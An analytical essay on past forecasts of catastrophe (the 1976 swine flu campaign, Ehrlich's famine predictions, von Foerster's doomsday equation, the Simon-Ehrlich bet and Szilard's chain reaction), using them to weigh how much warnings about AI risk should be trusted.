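In early 1976 a swine influenza virus killed a young soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Blood tests suggested that some 200 other soldiers had caught it. Scientists thought the virus was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Many also expected a pandemic about every eleven years, and the last had been in 1968. In March President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate every American. Vaccinations began in October, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. The government stopped the programme in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis. The vaccine had caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 400 in all.

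Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reconstructed the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study the government had commissioned. The experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%. As the advice moved up through the government, the uncertainty dropped out. In a note to the White House budget office, the health secretary wrote of projections that the virus would kill a million Americans that year.

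The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign is an awkward case for the argument that even a 10% chance of a pandemic justifies tough measures. The experts' probabilities may have been perfectly reasonable, but acting on them still injured several hundred people for no benefit. By contrast, the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Slate Star Codex praises, gave good advice in 2020 despite a wrong forecast. She wrote on 6 February that the coronavirus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic, but urged readers to stock up on food anyway.

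Piper's readers would have lost very little if the virus had fizzled out, because they would have eaten the food. Ford's programme could have limited its losses in a similar way. Neustadt and Fineberg criticized officials for treating production and vaccination as a single decision. The government could have produced and stored the vaccine in the spring and waited for a second outbreak before using it, although stored doses would have taken some weeks to reach people. Officials also had not agreed at what point a lack of further cases would make them reconsider.

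The two alarms also rested on different evidence. In March 2020, cases outside China were doubling every four days across dozens of countries. The evidence in 1976 was a single cluster at the Fort Dix army base, a resemblance to the 1918 virus, and a theory about eleven-year cycles. Cases did not grow after Fort Dix, so nobody had a doubling time to extrapolate.

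## The population bomb: growth came, famine did not

Paul Ehrlich had a measured growth rate to extrapolate, unlike the officials who feared swine flu. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he put the doubling time of the world's population at about 37 years, and it grew at almost exactly that rate for the next two decades. He also predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famine on that scale did not occur.

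### Two forecasts in one book

Population is one of the easier things to forecast a generation ahead, and the growth forecast was mostly arithmetic. The world had about 3.5 billion people, and roughly 40% of those in poor countries were under 15. Once those children grew up, there would be far more couples than before, so the population would keep growing for decades even if each couple had fewer children than their parents had.

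For the famine forecast to come true, food production also had to fall far behind population growth, and Ehrlich had some evidence that this was happening. Harvests in poor countries had kept pace with population until about 1958 and then started to fall behind. After two bad years, the world had 2% less food per person in 1966 than the year before, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. Good weather in 1967 brought only a partial recovery.

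In the prologue, Ehrlich predicted famines in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" and a substantial rise in the world death rate that nothing could prevent. Later in the book he was less sure. He wrote that hunger would stay at its present level for perhaps two decades if the optimists were right, and that massive famines would come "certainly by the early 1980's" if the pessimists were. He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists and advised people to plan as if they were correct. That advice is reasonable even if famine is only fairly likely, but in the prologue he presented famine as certain and left out his doubts, much as doubts were left out with swine flu in 1976.

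Ehrlich also sketched three scenarios for the following fifteen years or so, which he called possibilities, not predictions. Two of them end in nuclear attacks. In the third, as many as half a billion people starve, and he challenged readers to invent a more optimistic scenario.

### What happened to people and food

The figures below are approximate. They come from United Nations population and food statistics, except for the third column, which shows what a constant 37-year doubling time would have produced.

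| Year | World population (billions) | Population if it had doubled every 37 years from 1968 (billions) | Births per woman | Cereal yield (tonnes per hectare) | Calories per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 2,400 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2,500 |
| 1990 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2,600 |
| 2000 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2,700 |
| 2010 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 2,800 |
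| 2020 | 7.9 | 9.3 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 2,900 |

Ehrlich called it absurd to assume that the population would keep doubling forever, but the doubling trend was an excellent forecast for twenty or thirty years. Food per person rose in every decade of that period.

The death rate, which he had forecast would rise, fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, a hostile obituary in Reason. The obituary also compares the 37% of people in developing countries who were undernourished in 1969–71 with 8.2% in 2024, but the later figure covers the whole world, so the true fall is smaller. More than 600 million people are still undernourished.

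Famines continued, but on a far smaller scale than Ehrlich expected. Estimates of famine deaths are rough because deaths from hunger are usually hard to separate from deaths from disease and war.

| Period | Famine | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–61 | China | 15 to 45 million |
| 1970s | All famines, including Bangladesh and Cambodia | 4 to 5 million |
| 1980s | Ethiopia, the decade's worst | 400,000 to 1 million |
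| 1990s | North Korea, the decade's worst | 240,000 to 3.5 million |
| 2000s | Congo, if hunger during the war counts as famine | Disputed |
| 2010s | Somalia, the decade's worst | About 260,000 |

The total for the 1970s comes from the economist Stephen Devereux, who attributed most of those deaths to war. "Hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, so Ehrlich's forecast was at least forty times too high. The worst famine of the century had ended seven years before his book came out. Mao's government caused it by seizing grain and forcing farmers into communes, and outsiders did not learn its full scale until the 1980s.

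Ehrlich later defended his number by arguing that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968, according to Wikipedia's article on *The Population Bomb*. This defense changes his forecast, which was that hunger would get far worse within about a decade. His book put existing starvation deaths at 3.5 million a year and cited an estimate that malnutrition killed five million children a year in India alone. At those rates, between 140 and 200 million people would have died over the next forty years without anything getting worse.

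### The wheat that was already in the ground

Ehrlich treated food and population as two runners, which is a fair way to set up the problem. If food output grows at a rate f and population at a rate p, food per person after t years is

food per person = starting level × e^((f − p) × t)

With population growing at 1.9% a year, food growth of 1.5% a year would leave each person with 4% less food after ten years, and food growth of 2.5% would leave each person with 6% more. If food output stopped growing, each person would have 17% less. Ehrlich knew the population figures well, but he could not have worked out from them how fast food output would grow.

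Ehrlich was right to doubt most of the ways he considered for raising food production, but he was wrong about yields. He expected little from new farmland or desalinated water, and most of the later increase did come from land that farmers were already using.

Traditional wheat grew tall and top-heavy when farmers added more fertilizer, and fell over before harvest. In Mexico, the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug crossed local wheat with a short Japanese type. The new plants had stiff stalks that stayed upright under a heavy head of grain, and they put more of their growth into grain. They also tolerated different day lengths, so varieties from Mexico could grow in India. Breeders in the Philippines did much the same for rice. These crops, together with fertilizer and irrigation, made up the Green Revolution.

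Ehrlich knew about the new grains and called them the programme with the most potential to reduce the coming famines. He wrote that they could at least double yields in good conditions. He cited Lester Brown, an American agricultural official, who reported that farmers had planted about 16 million acres of them in the 1967–68 season and might double that the next year. West Pakistan expected its wheat harvest to beat the previous record by 10%. Brown also mentioned that very high rice prices had made farmers more interested in the new seed. Scarcity had raised prices, and high prices were encouraging farmers to adopt a remedy. Ehrlich quoted the passage but did not point out this counteracting feedback.

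Ehrlich thought it wise to accept the pessimistic estimates until the new grains had proved successful, and he had reasons for caution. Nobody had grown these varieties over a large area for long, and the plant pathologist William Paddock warned that an unknown disease might wipe them out. Many farmers also lacked credit or irrigation. But Ehrlich's prologue gives no weight to the chance that the new grains would succeed, and it should have given some.

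Ehrlich's forecasts for India soon proved wrong. Madan Kaul, an Indian diplomat, hoped that the country would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, and Ehrlich called this a fantasy. He quoted Louis Bean, who thought the 1967–68 grain harvest of 93 to 95 million tons was about the maximum and gave two-to-one odds that harvests would stay between 88 and 96 million for the next two or three years. India harvested about 108 million in 1970–71. Another expert, Raymond Ewell, could not see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980. By then it had some 170 million more and was feeding them, though many of them badly. Kaul was too optimistic about how smooth the change would be, since bad harvests brought back large imports in the mid-1970s, but he was much closer to being right than Ehrlich.

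A serious food shortage does not automatically lead to mass death. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, a famine year, than in the years around it. Labourers had lost wages because of floods while prices rose, so people starved because they could not buy food. Sen also argued that democracies with a free press almost never suffer major famines, because their governments have to respond. Independent India has had terrible hunger but no famine on the colonial scale. Ehrlich's forecast therefore depended on failures both to grow enough food and to get it to people.

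### Fewer children

Ehrlich understood why birth rates had fallen in rich countries. Children had stopped being useful farmhands and had become expensive to raise and educate, so people wanted fewer of them. He did not expect the same change soon in poor countries. He compared people encouraged by falling birth rates to someone who expects spring because the temperature rose from five below zero to three below on 22 December. He wrote that family planning did not work as population control because people in poor countries wanted large families.

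Ehrlich had evidence against his view here too. Japan had halved its birth rate, largely through legal abortion, and births were falling in Taiwan and South Korea. He discussed all three, but thought it would be extremely foolish to count on anything similar elsewhere in Asia, or in Africa or Latin America. Yet the average number of children per woman fell from nearly six to about two in India, and from more than five to fewer than two in Brazil. He warned that Costa Rica would have twice as many people to feed in 1983 as in 1966 if its growth continued, but its population grew by somewhat more than half. Sub-Saharan Africa fits his expectation best, since women there still have more than four children on average.

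According to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published*, Ehrlich dismissed all but political incentives as ways to change behavior. Forty years later, in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* (2008), he attributed the fall in birth rates to schooling, especially for women, along with new jobs for women, information about contraception and the rising cost of large families. Most of these affect what parents want, which he had thought would hardly change in time.

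In 1968 it was reasonable to fear a serious famine within ten years. India had just relied on American wheat to get through two droughts, and several experts were as pessimistic as Ehrlich. The size of the fall in births would have been hard to foresee, and the fall came too slowly to prevent famine in the 1970s. The rise in yields was easier to foresee. On 8 March 1968, two months before the book came out, the head of the American aid agency gave a speech about the record harvests and called them a green revolution. That spring India harvested about 16.5 million tonnes of wheat, against a previous record of 12 million. A careful forecaster with this information could still have given a high probability of famine, but had no grounds for certainty.

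### The equation that reached infinity last month

Eight years before Ehrlich's book, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the world's population over nearly two thousand years, and the curve reached infinity on the date in the title, which has now passed.

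Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster's team assumed the opposite for humans. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can develop better technology, protect itself better and grow faster still. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the population N, which gives

dN/dt = N² / K

N(t) = K / (T − t)

Here K is a constant and T is doomsday. The formula has a doomsday because 1/N falls by the same amount, 1/K, every year, so it reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite. Exponential growth never becomes infinite, because its doubling time stays the same. On von Foerster's curve, the doubling time is always about half the time left until doomsday. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population would have been doubling every five years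 by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The team let the data choose the exponent as well as K and T, and got

N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula fit their data very closely, with a typical error of 7%, because growth had been speeding up. Ehrlich listed past doubling times of 1,000 years, then 200, 80 and 37. For most of history, better farming and medicine had meant that more children survived, and the larger population produced further improvements. Population figures for the distant past were less certain than the fit suggests. The formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, while modern estimates range from 170 to 300 million.

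| Year | Population from the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate the formula requires | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern dates the formula's loss of accuracy to around 1993, when the actual and predicted totals diverged. The assumption behind the formula had failed about twenty years earlier, when the growth rate stopped rising and dropped below what the formula required. This was hard to see from the totals alone, because the population had started out above the curve and took years to fall back to it. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 piece in *Science*,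 "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", was right about the total, although growth was by then well below the required rate.

Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that von Foerster had left out the possibility that people would choose to have fewer children. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly argues in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) that technology kept improving, but people stopped turning the gains into more people. He adds that AI might restart the old pattern if money could buy more researchers directly.

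Von Foerster chose the exact date as a joke, since 13 November was his birthday, and the fit left an error of five and a half years either way. But the team was serious about the trend and expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to stop. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that he never believed in the doomsday and wanted people to control population growth before the planet's limits did. Couples eventually slowed the growth, mostly without a global plan.

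The 1960 paper was more accurate about food than Ehrlich was. It predicted that technology would keep everyone fed for at least three more generations, so that people would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. TIME reported on the paper that year, eight years before Ehrlich's book, and wrote that food technology in advanced countries was well ahead of population growth and that poorer countries could gain time by improving theirs.

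### The bet on five metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human inventiveness made resources more plentiful over time, offered to bet on the price of any raw materials his opponents chose. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the basket cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the basket's inflation-adjusted price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

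Simon reasoned that when a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to look for more of it, use less of it or replace it, as telephone companies replaced copper wire with glass fibre. But he was also lucky with the dates. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of inflation and oil shocks, a deep recession followed, and in 1985 the cartel that had been keeping the price of tin high collapsed. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later reran the bet over every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them.

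Perry (2026) writes in *Should we fear falling birth rates more than overpopulation?* that the two men were really betting on how many people the Earth could support. Metal prices are a poor measure of that because they swing with recessions and cartels, and people can go hungry while tungsten gets cheaper. The bet was specific enough for both men to tell who had won, but it deserves much less weight than the food figures.

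### What skeptics make of Ehrlich

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that building superhumanly smart AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. The essay describes both men as fatalists who alarmed intelligent people, demanded drastic measures and would never admit a mistake. Its best point comes from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world must survive before someone who predicted its end concludes that his reasons were wrong. The essay asks Yudkowsky to set such a deadline and predicts that he never will.

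Skeptics can fairly ask for the date, but comparing Yudkowsky's character to Ehrlich's proves less. Ehrlich's famine forecast failed because farmers were already planting short wheat, a remedy he discounted. His stubbornness explains only why he kept defending the forecast. To show that Yudkowsky is making the same mistake, a skeptic has to name a response that would avert the danger from AI as short wheat averted famine. Pessimists Archive suggests that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns. A commenter replied that limits probably exist, but might take effect only after AI was already smart enough to be dangerous. Scott Alexander objects more generally that a failed warning about one thing is weak evidence about another.

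Ehrlich's death in March 2026 prompted more commentary of this kind. Reason called him a reverse Cassandra, whose false prophecies people believed. Easterbrook (2026), in *How fear of overpopulation transmuted to fear of underpopulation*, blames Ehrlich's error on what he calls the fallacy of the uninterrupted trend, and accuses Elon Musk of the same fallacy for expecting falling birth rates to end in collapse. Nater (2026), in *Experts: Low fertility may be good for the economy*, reports that two-thirds of people now live in countries where women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, the level that keeps a population stable. Easterbrook is right that trends get interrupted, but the population trend that Ehrlich extrapolated held up for about three decades, so knowing this does not help a forecaster judge when to stop trusting a trend.

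Skeptics also argue that exaggerated fear does harm. James Lewis warns in his CSIS commentary that it leads to bad policy, and population control is a severe example. Ehrlich wanted population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". During India's state of emergency in the mid-1970s, officials sterilized more than eight million people in one year, many of them under threat of losing pay, housing or rations. China limited most couples to one child from 1980. Pessimists Archive presents both policies as results of governments adopting Ehrlich's ideas, and Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* says in its subtitle that Ehrlich's book triggered a wave of repression.

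The dates show that the book deserves less of the blame than this. India had run a birth control programme since 1951, and Ehrlich reported in 1968 that people there had recently discussed compulsory sterilization for fathers of three or more children. The idea did not come from him, but he approved of it and wrote that the United States should have offered helicopters and surgical equipment to help carry it out. In China, births per woman had already fallen by more than half in the ten years before the one-child rule, under an earlier campaign that also relied on heavy pressure.

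In his last chapter, Ehrlich compared his position to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe choice because a mistaken believer loses nothing. If he was wrong and the famines never came, he wrote, people would still be better fed, better housed and happier. That would be true of building schools and clinics, but it is false of forced sterilization, which left people in India permanently infertile. It is also false of the policy in his cheerful scenario, where the United States stops sending food to India because it considers the country beyond hope.

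### Did the warning bring the rescue?

One defence of Ehrlich is that the predicted famine did not happen because he and others raised the alarm. This is partly sound. As Steven Novella argues in *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018), famine was avoided partly because people worked hard to prevent it. He compares the Green Revolution to the repair of the Y2K bug, a fault that threatened to crash computers on 1 January 2000. Programmers spent years fixing it, little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had never been real.

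But *The Population Bomb* was not the reason they did so. The Rockefeller Foundation started its crop programme in Mexico in 1943, and Borlaug joined it the next year. The rice institute in the Philippines opened in 1960. India bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966. Ehrlich's book came out in May 1968, and according to Smithsonian magazine, people ignored it at first. The decisive harvests came before the book had made him a regular guest on American television.

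Worry about population probably did help to prevent famine, but the credit belongs to people who were worrying twenty years before Ehrlich and thought that research could help. Fear of hunger in crowded countries, and of the communism that might follow, helped persuade American foundations and officials to pay for plant breeding.

The book may have had more influence on births. It sold more than two million copies, and Ehrlich became the first president of the campaign group Zero Population Growth, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*. But its readers were mostly American, and the births that mattered were in Asia, Africa and Latin America. American spending on birth control was already rising, from $33 million in 1967 to a planned $56 million in 1968, by Ehrlich's own figures.

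This defence also works only if the forecast left room for people to act. Ehrlich had written that hundreds of millions would die whatever anyone did, so if emergency efforts did save them, he was wrong about that as well.

### Was only the timing wrong?

In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), Paul and Anne Ehrlich maintained that the original book's basic message was even more important than it had been forty years earlier. They conceded that its scenarios were "way off, especially in their timing", and that they had underestimated the resilience of the world system. Hektoen International quotes Paul Ehrlich as saying that his basic claim was that population growth was a major problem. He said 58 academies of science had agreed with him by 1994.

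Novella answers that without the dates, the only claim left is that a finite planet cannot support an unlimited number of people. That claim is true, but nobody disputed it, and it does not help anyone decide what to do in the next ten years.

Timing was also the main point of the 1968 argument. Ewell, Ehrlich's expert on India, thought the country could feed 200 million more people by 2000 and perhaps by 1990, but not by 1980, because learning new techniques takes time. Ehrlich likewise dismissed sea farming and protein grown on petroleum largely because they would come too late. If the crisis was thirty years away instead of ten, those arguments and the case for emergency measures are much weaker.

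Better harvests also delayed the danger long enough for birth rates to fall. Ehrlich wrote that they could only postpone the day of reckoning unless people brought population under control, and Borlaug said much the same when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970. Over the next several decades, the number of births per woman halved. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at just over 10 billion in about 2080 and then decline.

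The Ehrlichs may still be right that humanity is living beyond its means. In *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), including Ehrlich, argue that there are already more people than the planet can sustain. Depleted groundwater, eroded soil and a changing climate could all cut harvests, and the modern food supply depends on fertilizer and fuel that a war could interrupt. These are reasons to worry about the next fifty years, and forecasters can test each one separately. In 1968, Ehrlich made a different claim, that mass starvation would come within a decade or so.

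## The nuclear chain reaction: a mechanism foreseen before it was found

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard described a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atomic nucleus that breaks up causes others to break up. Nobody had ever observed this kind of growth, unlike the population growth that Ehrlich extrapolated. Twelve years later, two such reactions destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Proponents cite the episode because Szilard reasoned from a mechanism, without earlier cases, while more eminent physicists dismissed the idea. People who retell the story usually leave out the five years he spent looking unsuccessfully for an element that would work.

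### Thirty years of talk about atomic energy

By 1933 physicists had long known that atoms hold enormous energy, because radium gives off heat for centuries with no fuel, but they did not know whether anyone could release it quickly. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the chemist Frederick Soddy, who in 1903 called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a detonator. H. G. Wells drew on Soddy's work for his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which features atomic bombs. Szilard read it shortly before he left Berlin.

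In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who said we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. People who quote the remark often leave out the qualification. Two of his colleagues had recently split lithium by firing protons at it, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it released. Rutherford was right about that method, which has never released more energy than it used.

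His broader arguments were weaker. He once assured a friend that if releasing the energy were feasible, it should have happened long ago on a planet this old. It had, about two billion years ago, when uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon sustained natural chain reactions, but nobody discovered this until 1972. Edward Teller, who later worked on the hydrogen bomb, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Rutherford thought it too hard to get nuclei close together. That is a good objection to using protons, which nuclei repel because both are positively charged. But it does not apply to neutrons, which have no charge, and James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before.

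Szilard reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction. He remembered having the idea as he crossed a London street. Many accounts date this to the morning after Rutherford's speech, but the BBC's *A Point of View* dates it to about two weeks after the report in *The Times*.

### The multiplication factor

Whether a chain reaction grows depends on the multiplication factor, k, the average number of new fissions (splittings of a nucleus) that each fission causes. It plays the same part as the reproduction number R in an epidemic. If there are N0 fissions in the first generation, then n generations later there are

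N(n) = N0 × k^n

Each fission of uranium releases about 2.5 neutrons on average. For the reaction to sustain itself (k = 1), 40% of them must cause another fission. The others escape through the surface or are absorbed without causing fission. A larger lump has less surface for its volume and so loses a smaller share of its neutrons, which is why the reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass.

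Small differences in k matter a great deal. Here is what becomes of a million fissions after 100 generations.

| k | Fissions in the 100th generation after the first |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27 |
| 0.99 | 366,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1.01 | 2,700,000 |
| 1.1 | 13.8 billion |

In a bomb k is much higher. If it is 2 and the reaction starts with a single fission, then after 80 generations there are 2^80 fissions, or about 1.2 × 10^24, in the latest generation and about 2.4 × 10^24 in total. That many fissions split nearly a kilogram of uranium, roughly the amount that split in the Hiroshima bomb. Each generation takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole process takes less than a millionth of a second.

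The last ten generations release 99.9% of the energy. A bomb that blew itself apart after 70 generations instead of 80 would therefore explode with the force of about 16 tons of TNT instead of 16,000. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how this problem nearly misled the American programme. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily, but a bomb that relied on them would heat up and blow itself apart too early. The Americans did not consider using fast neutrons for two years, until the British told them about the problem.

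### Why the first reactor did not run away

Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who had moved to America, ran the first artificial chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes the reactor as a stack of 45,000 graphite blocks with about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide, under the stands of a university sports ground. The graphite slowed the neutrons. After measuring smaller stacks, Fermi announced beforehand that pulling one control rod out another twelve inches would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a 16,000-fold increase, before he shut the reactor down.

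The multiplication factor in Fermi's graphite pile was 1.0006, so the reaction took about 1,155 generations to double. Most neutrons in such a pile cause their next fission within about a thousandth of a second. On their own, they would have doubled the reaction in little more than one second, too fast for anyone to control by hand. But about 0.65% of the neutrons are released later, after about 13 seconds on average, as fission fragments decay. These delayed neutrons raise the average time per generation to about 0.085 seconds, so doubling takes roughly a minute and a half, close to the two minutes that Fermi's team observed.

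The delay gives operators time to react only while the reaction depends on the delayed neutrons, up to a k of about 1.0065. Above that, the prompt neutrons can multiply on their own, and the power rises too quickly for anyone to react. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Fermi's understanding protected Chicago, since there were hardly any formal safety measures. They also conclude that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well.

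That is a fair description of Fermi in 1942, who had several years of measurements behind him. But nobody had that understanding when Szilard had his idea, because physicists discovered delayed neutrons only in 1939. Someone reasoning from the two-neutron mechanism alone could have concluded that a chain reaction would either die out or run away, and could never be controlled. That conclusion would have been wrong, even though the mechanism was right, because delayed neutrons make control possible.

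### A prediction with a missing element

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used the story since 2014 to answer experts who say that dangerous AI is centuries away. He argues that someone may see how to do a thing only hours after an authority calls it impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares draw two lessons from the story in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (2025), a supplement to their book on AI risk. One is that a person can sometimes work out that a technology is possible, and so know before everyone else that drastic change is coming. The other is that first intuitions about such changes are often wrong, even those of a great expert. They reject a third lesson, that every remote danger deserves attention.

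Their account links Szilard's street crossing in 1933 directly to Fermi's doubts, but Fermi was responding to the discovery of fission more than five years later. Russell's "hours" likewise measure the time it took to have an idea. Physicists did not find out that a real element behaved as the idea required until 1939.

In 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent and asked the authorities to keep it secret. He favoured beryllium, a light metal, because the published atomic masses suggested that breaking it up would release energy. Better measurements showed that knocking a neutron out of it takes energy. The patent also relied on particles made of two or four neutrons bound together, which nobody had shown to exist. A draft from March 1934 named uranium and thorium as candidates, but Szilard cut that passage from the final version. He later tested the metal indium, which did not work either.

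The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), that the physicists who ignored Szilard were neither fools nor unimaginative, and he thinks it was reasonable at the time to regard Szilard as something of a crank. Szilard had shown that a chain reaction would follow if a reaction triggered by one neutron released more than one. But nobody knew of any such reaction, and none of his suggestions had experimental support.

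The decisive discovery, nuclear fission, came from people who were not looking for a chain reaction. Fermi's team in Rome had split uranium in 1934 without realizing it. They thought they had made new, heavier elements, and Fermi received a Nobel Prize partly for this in 1938. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but she offered no proof and few people took notice. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin were trying to identify the products of the same kind of experiment and found barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split.

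That same month, on 21 December, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. He cancelled the withdrawal after hearing about fission in January.

Once people knew about fission, the most important part of the idea, the chain reaction was no longer hard to foresee. According to Ord, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of it in the previous six years, but Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each saw the possibility within about a week of one another. This weakens the view that a lone visionary saw what the experts could not.

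A similar idea can also turn out to be wrong. In the late 1990s a team in Texas reported that X-rays could trigger the sudden release of energy stored in a rare form of hafnium, a metal. If so, a very small amount might make a powerful bomb, and the American military took an interest. Other physicists then tried much stronger X-rays and found no effect. A layperson could not have judged from logic alone that Szilard's argument was right and the hafnium argument wrong, because both depended on how a particular nucleus behaved.

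An essay in UnHerd makes a more modest claim for the precedent. It argues that a layperson in the early 1930s who saw Soddy and Rutherford disagree should have been uncertain, and that anyone uncertain whether a technology could destroy civilization should be somewhat afraid. The uncertainty was justified, but a layperson could not tell from two experts' disagreement whether the chance was 2% or 40%, or whether to expect the weapon in ten years or a hundred. Even Szilard could not have answered those questions in 1933.

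### What Szilard gained by being early

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, commissioned Katja Grace to check whether Szilard had foreseen nuclear weapons and reduced the danger. MIRI's *New report* (2015) credits him with several correct predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. But his patent did not keep the technology secret or interest the military in it.

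Szilard's 1939 campaign to stop physicists from publishing did better at first, but it failed when Joliot-Curie published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons. That prompted several governments to start weapons programmes. MIRI thinks Szilard's secrecy efforts probably slowed the German programme somewhat, although it fell far behind the American one for other reasons. One success came in 1940, when Fermi's team held back measurements showing that graphite was suitable for a reactor. German physicists had wrongly ruled graphite out and relied on scarce heavy water instead.

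Szilard is most famous for the letter to President Roosevelt that he drafted and Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. UnHerd credits it with sparking the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, but Wellerstein disagrees. The letter led to a small committee that paid for experiments. The push to build a bomb came from British scientists in 1941, and Wellerstein told Grace that without the letter the timing would probably have been about the same. So the story is better evidence that someone can see a danger early than that seeing it early changes what happens.

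### Was 10% too low?

Around the beginning of February 1939, Szilard asked his friend Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to urge Fermi to keep quiet about chain reactions. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium gave off neutrons when it split and that a chain reaction could then be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard gave this account many years later.

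Yudkowsky accepts Rabi's point but thinks Fermi's estimate was too low. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he argues that there was no physical reason to call a chain reaction improbable. Nobody had demonstrated one, but nobody would have done so by then even if it was possible. He calls a chain reaction the "default projection from what was already known", meaning that only a new fact of physics could have ruled it out. He suspects that Fermi was trying to appear sober and skeptical, and would have said 1% if he had anticipated Rabi's answer.

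Yudkowsky adds that Fermi later said nuclear energy was fifty years away, two years before building the pile himself. Yudkowsky gives no source and says he is going from memory, so the claim is weak evidence.

Readers of the essay replied that in early 1939 no one had yet observed whether splitting uranium releases neutrons, so either answer would have been a new fact. Uranium has more neutrons for each proton than lighter elements do, so its fragments start with about a dozen too many. The fragments could release some of these as free neutrons, or keep them all and correct the imbalance by beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton. Both happen, and two or three neutrons escape on average, but nobody could have known that number without measuring it.

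A second reason for doubt was that more than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. The reaction depends on uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, and no other natural material would have worked. Plutonium also works, but making enough of it takes a reactor, and the first reactors ran on uranium-235. In the discussion, Yudkowsky conceded that if every practical route depended on this one isotope, Fermi may have been right to say 10%. He and Soares repeat the criticism of Fermi in their 2025 account without the concession.

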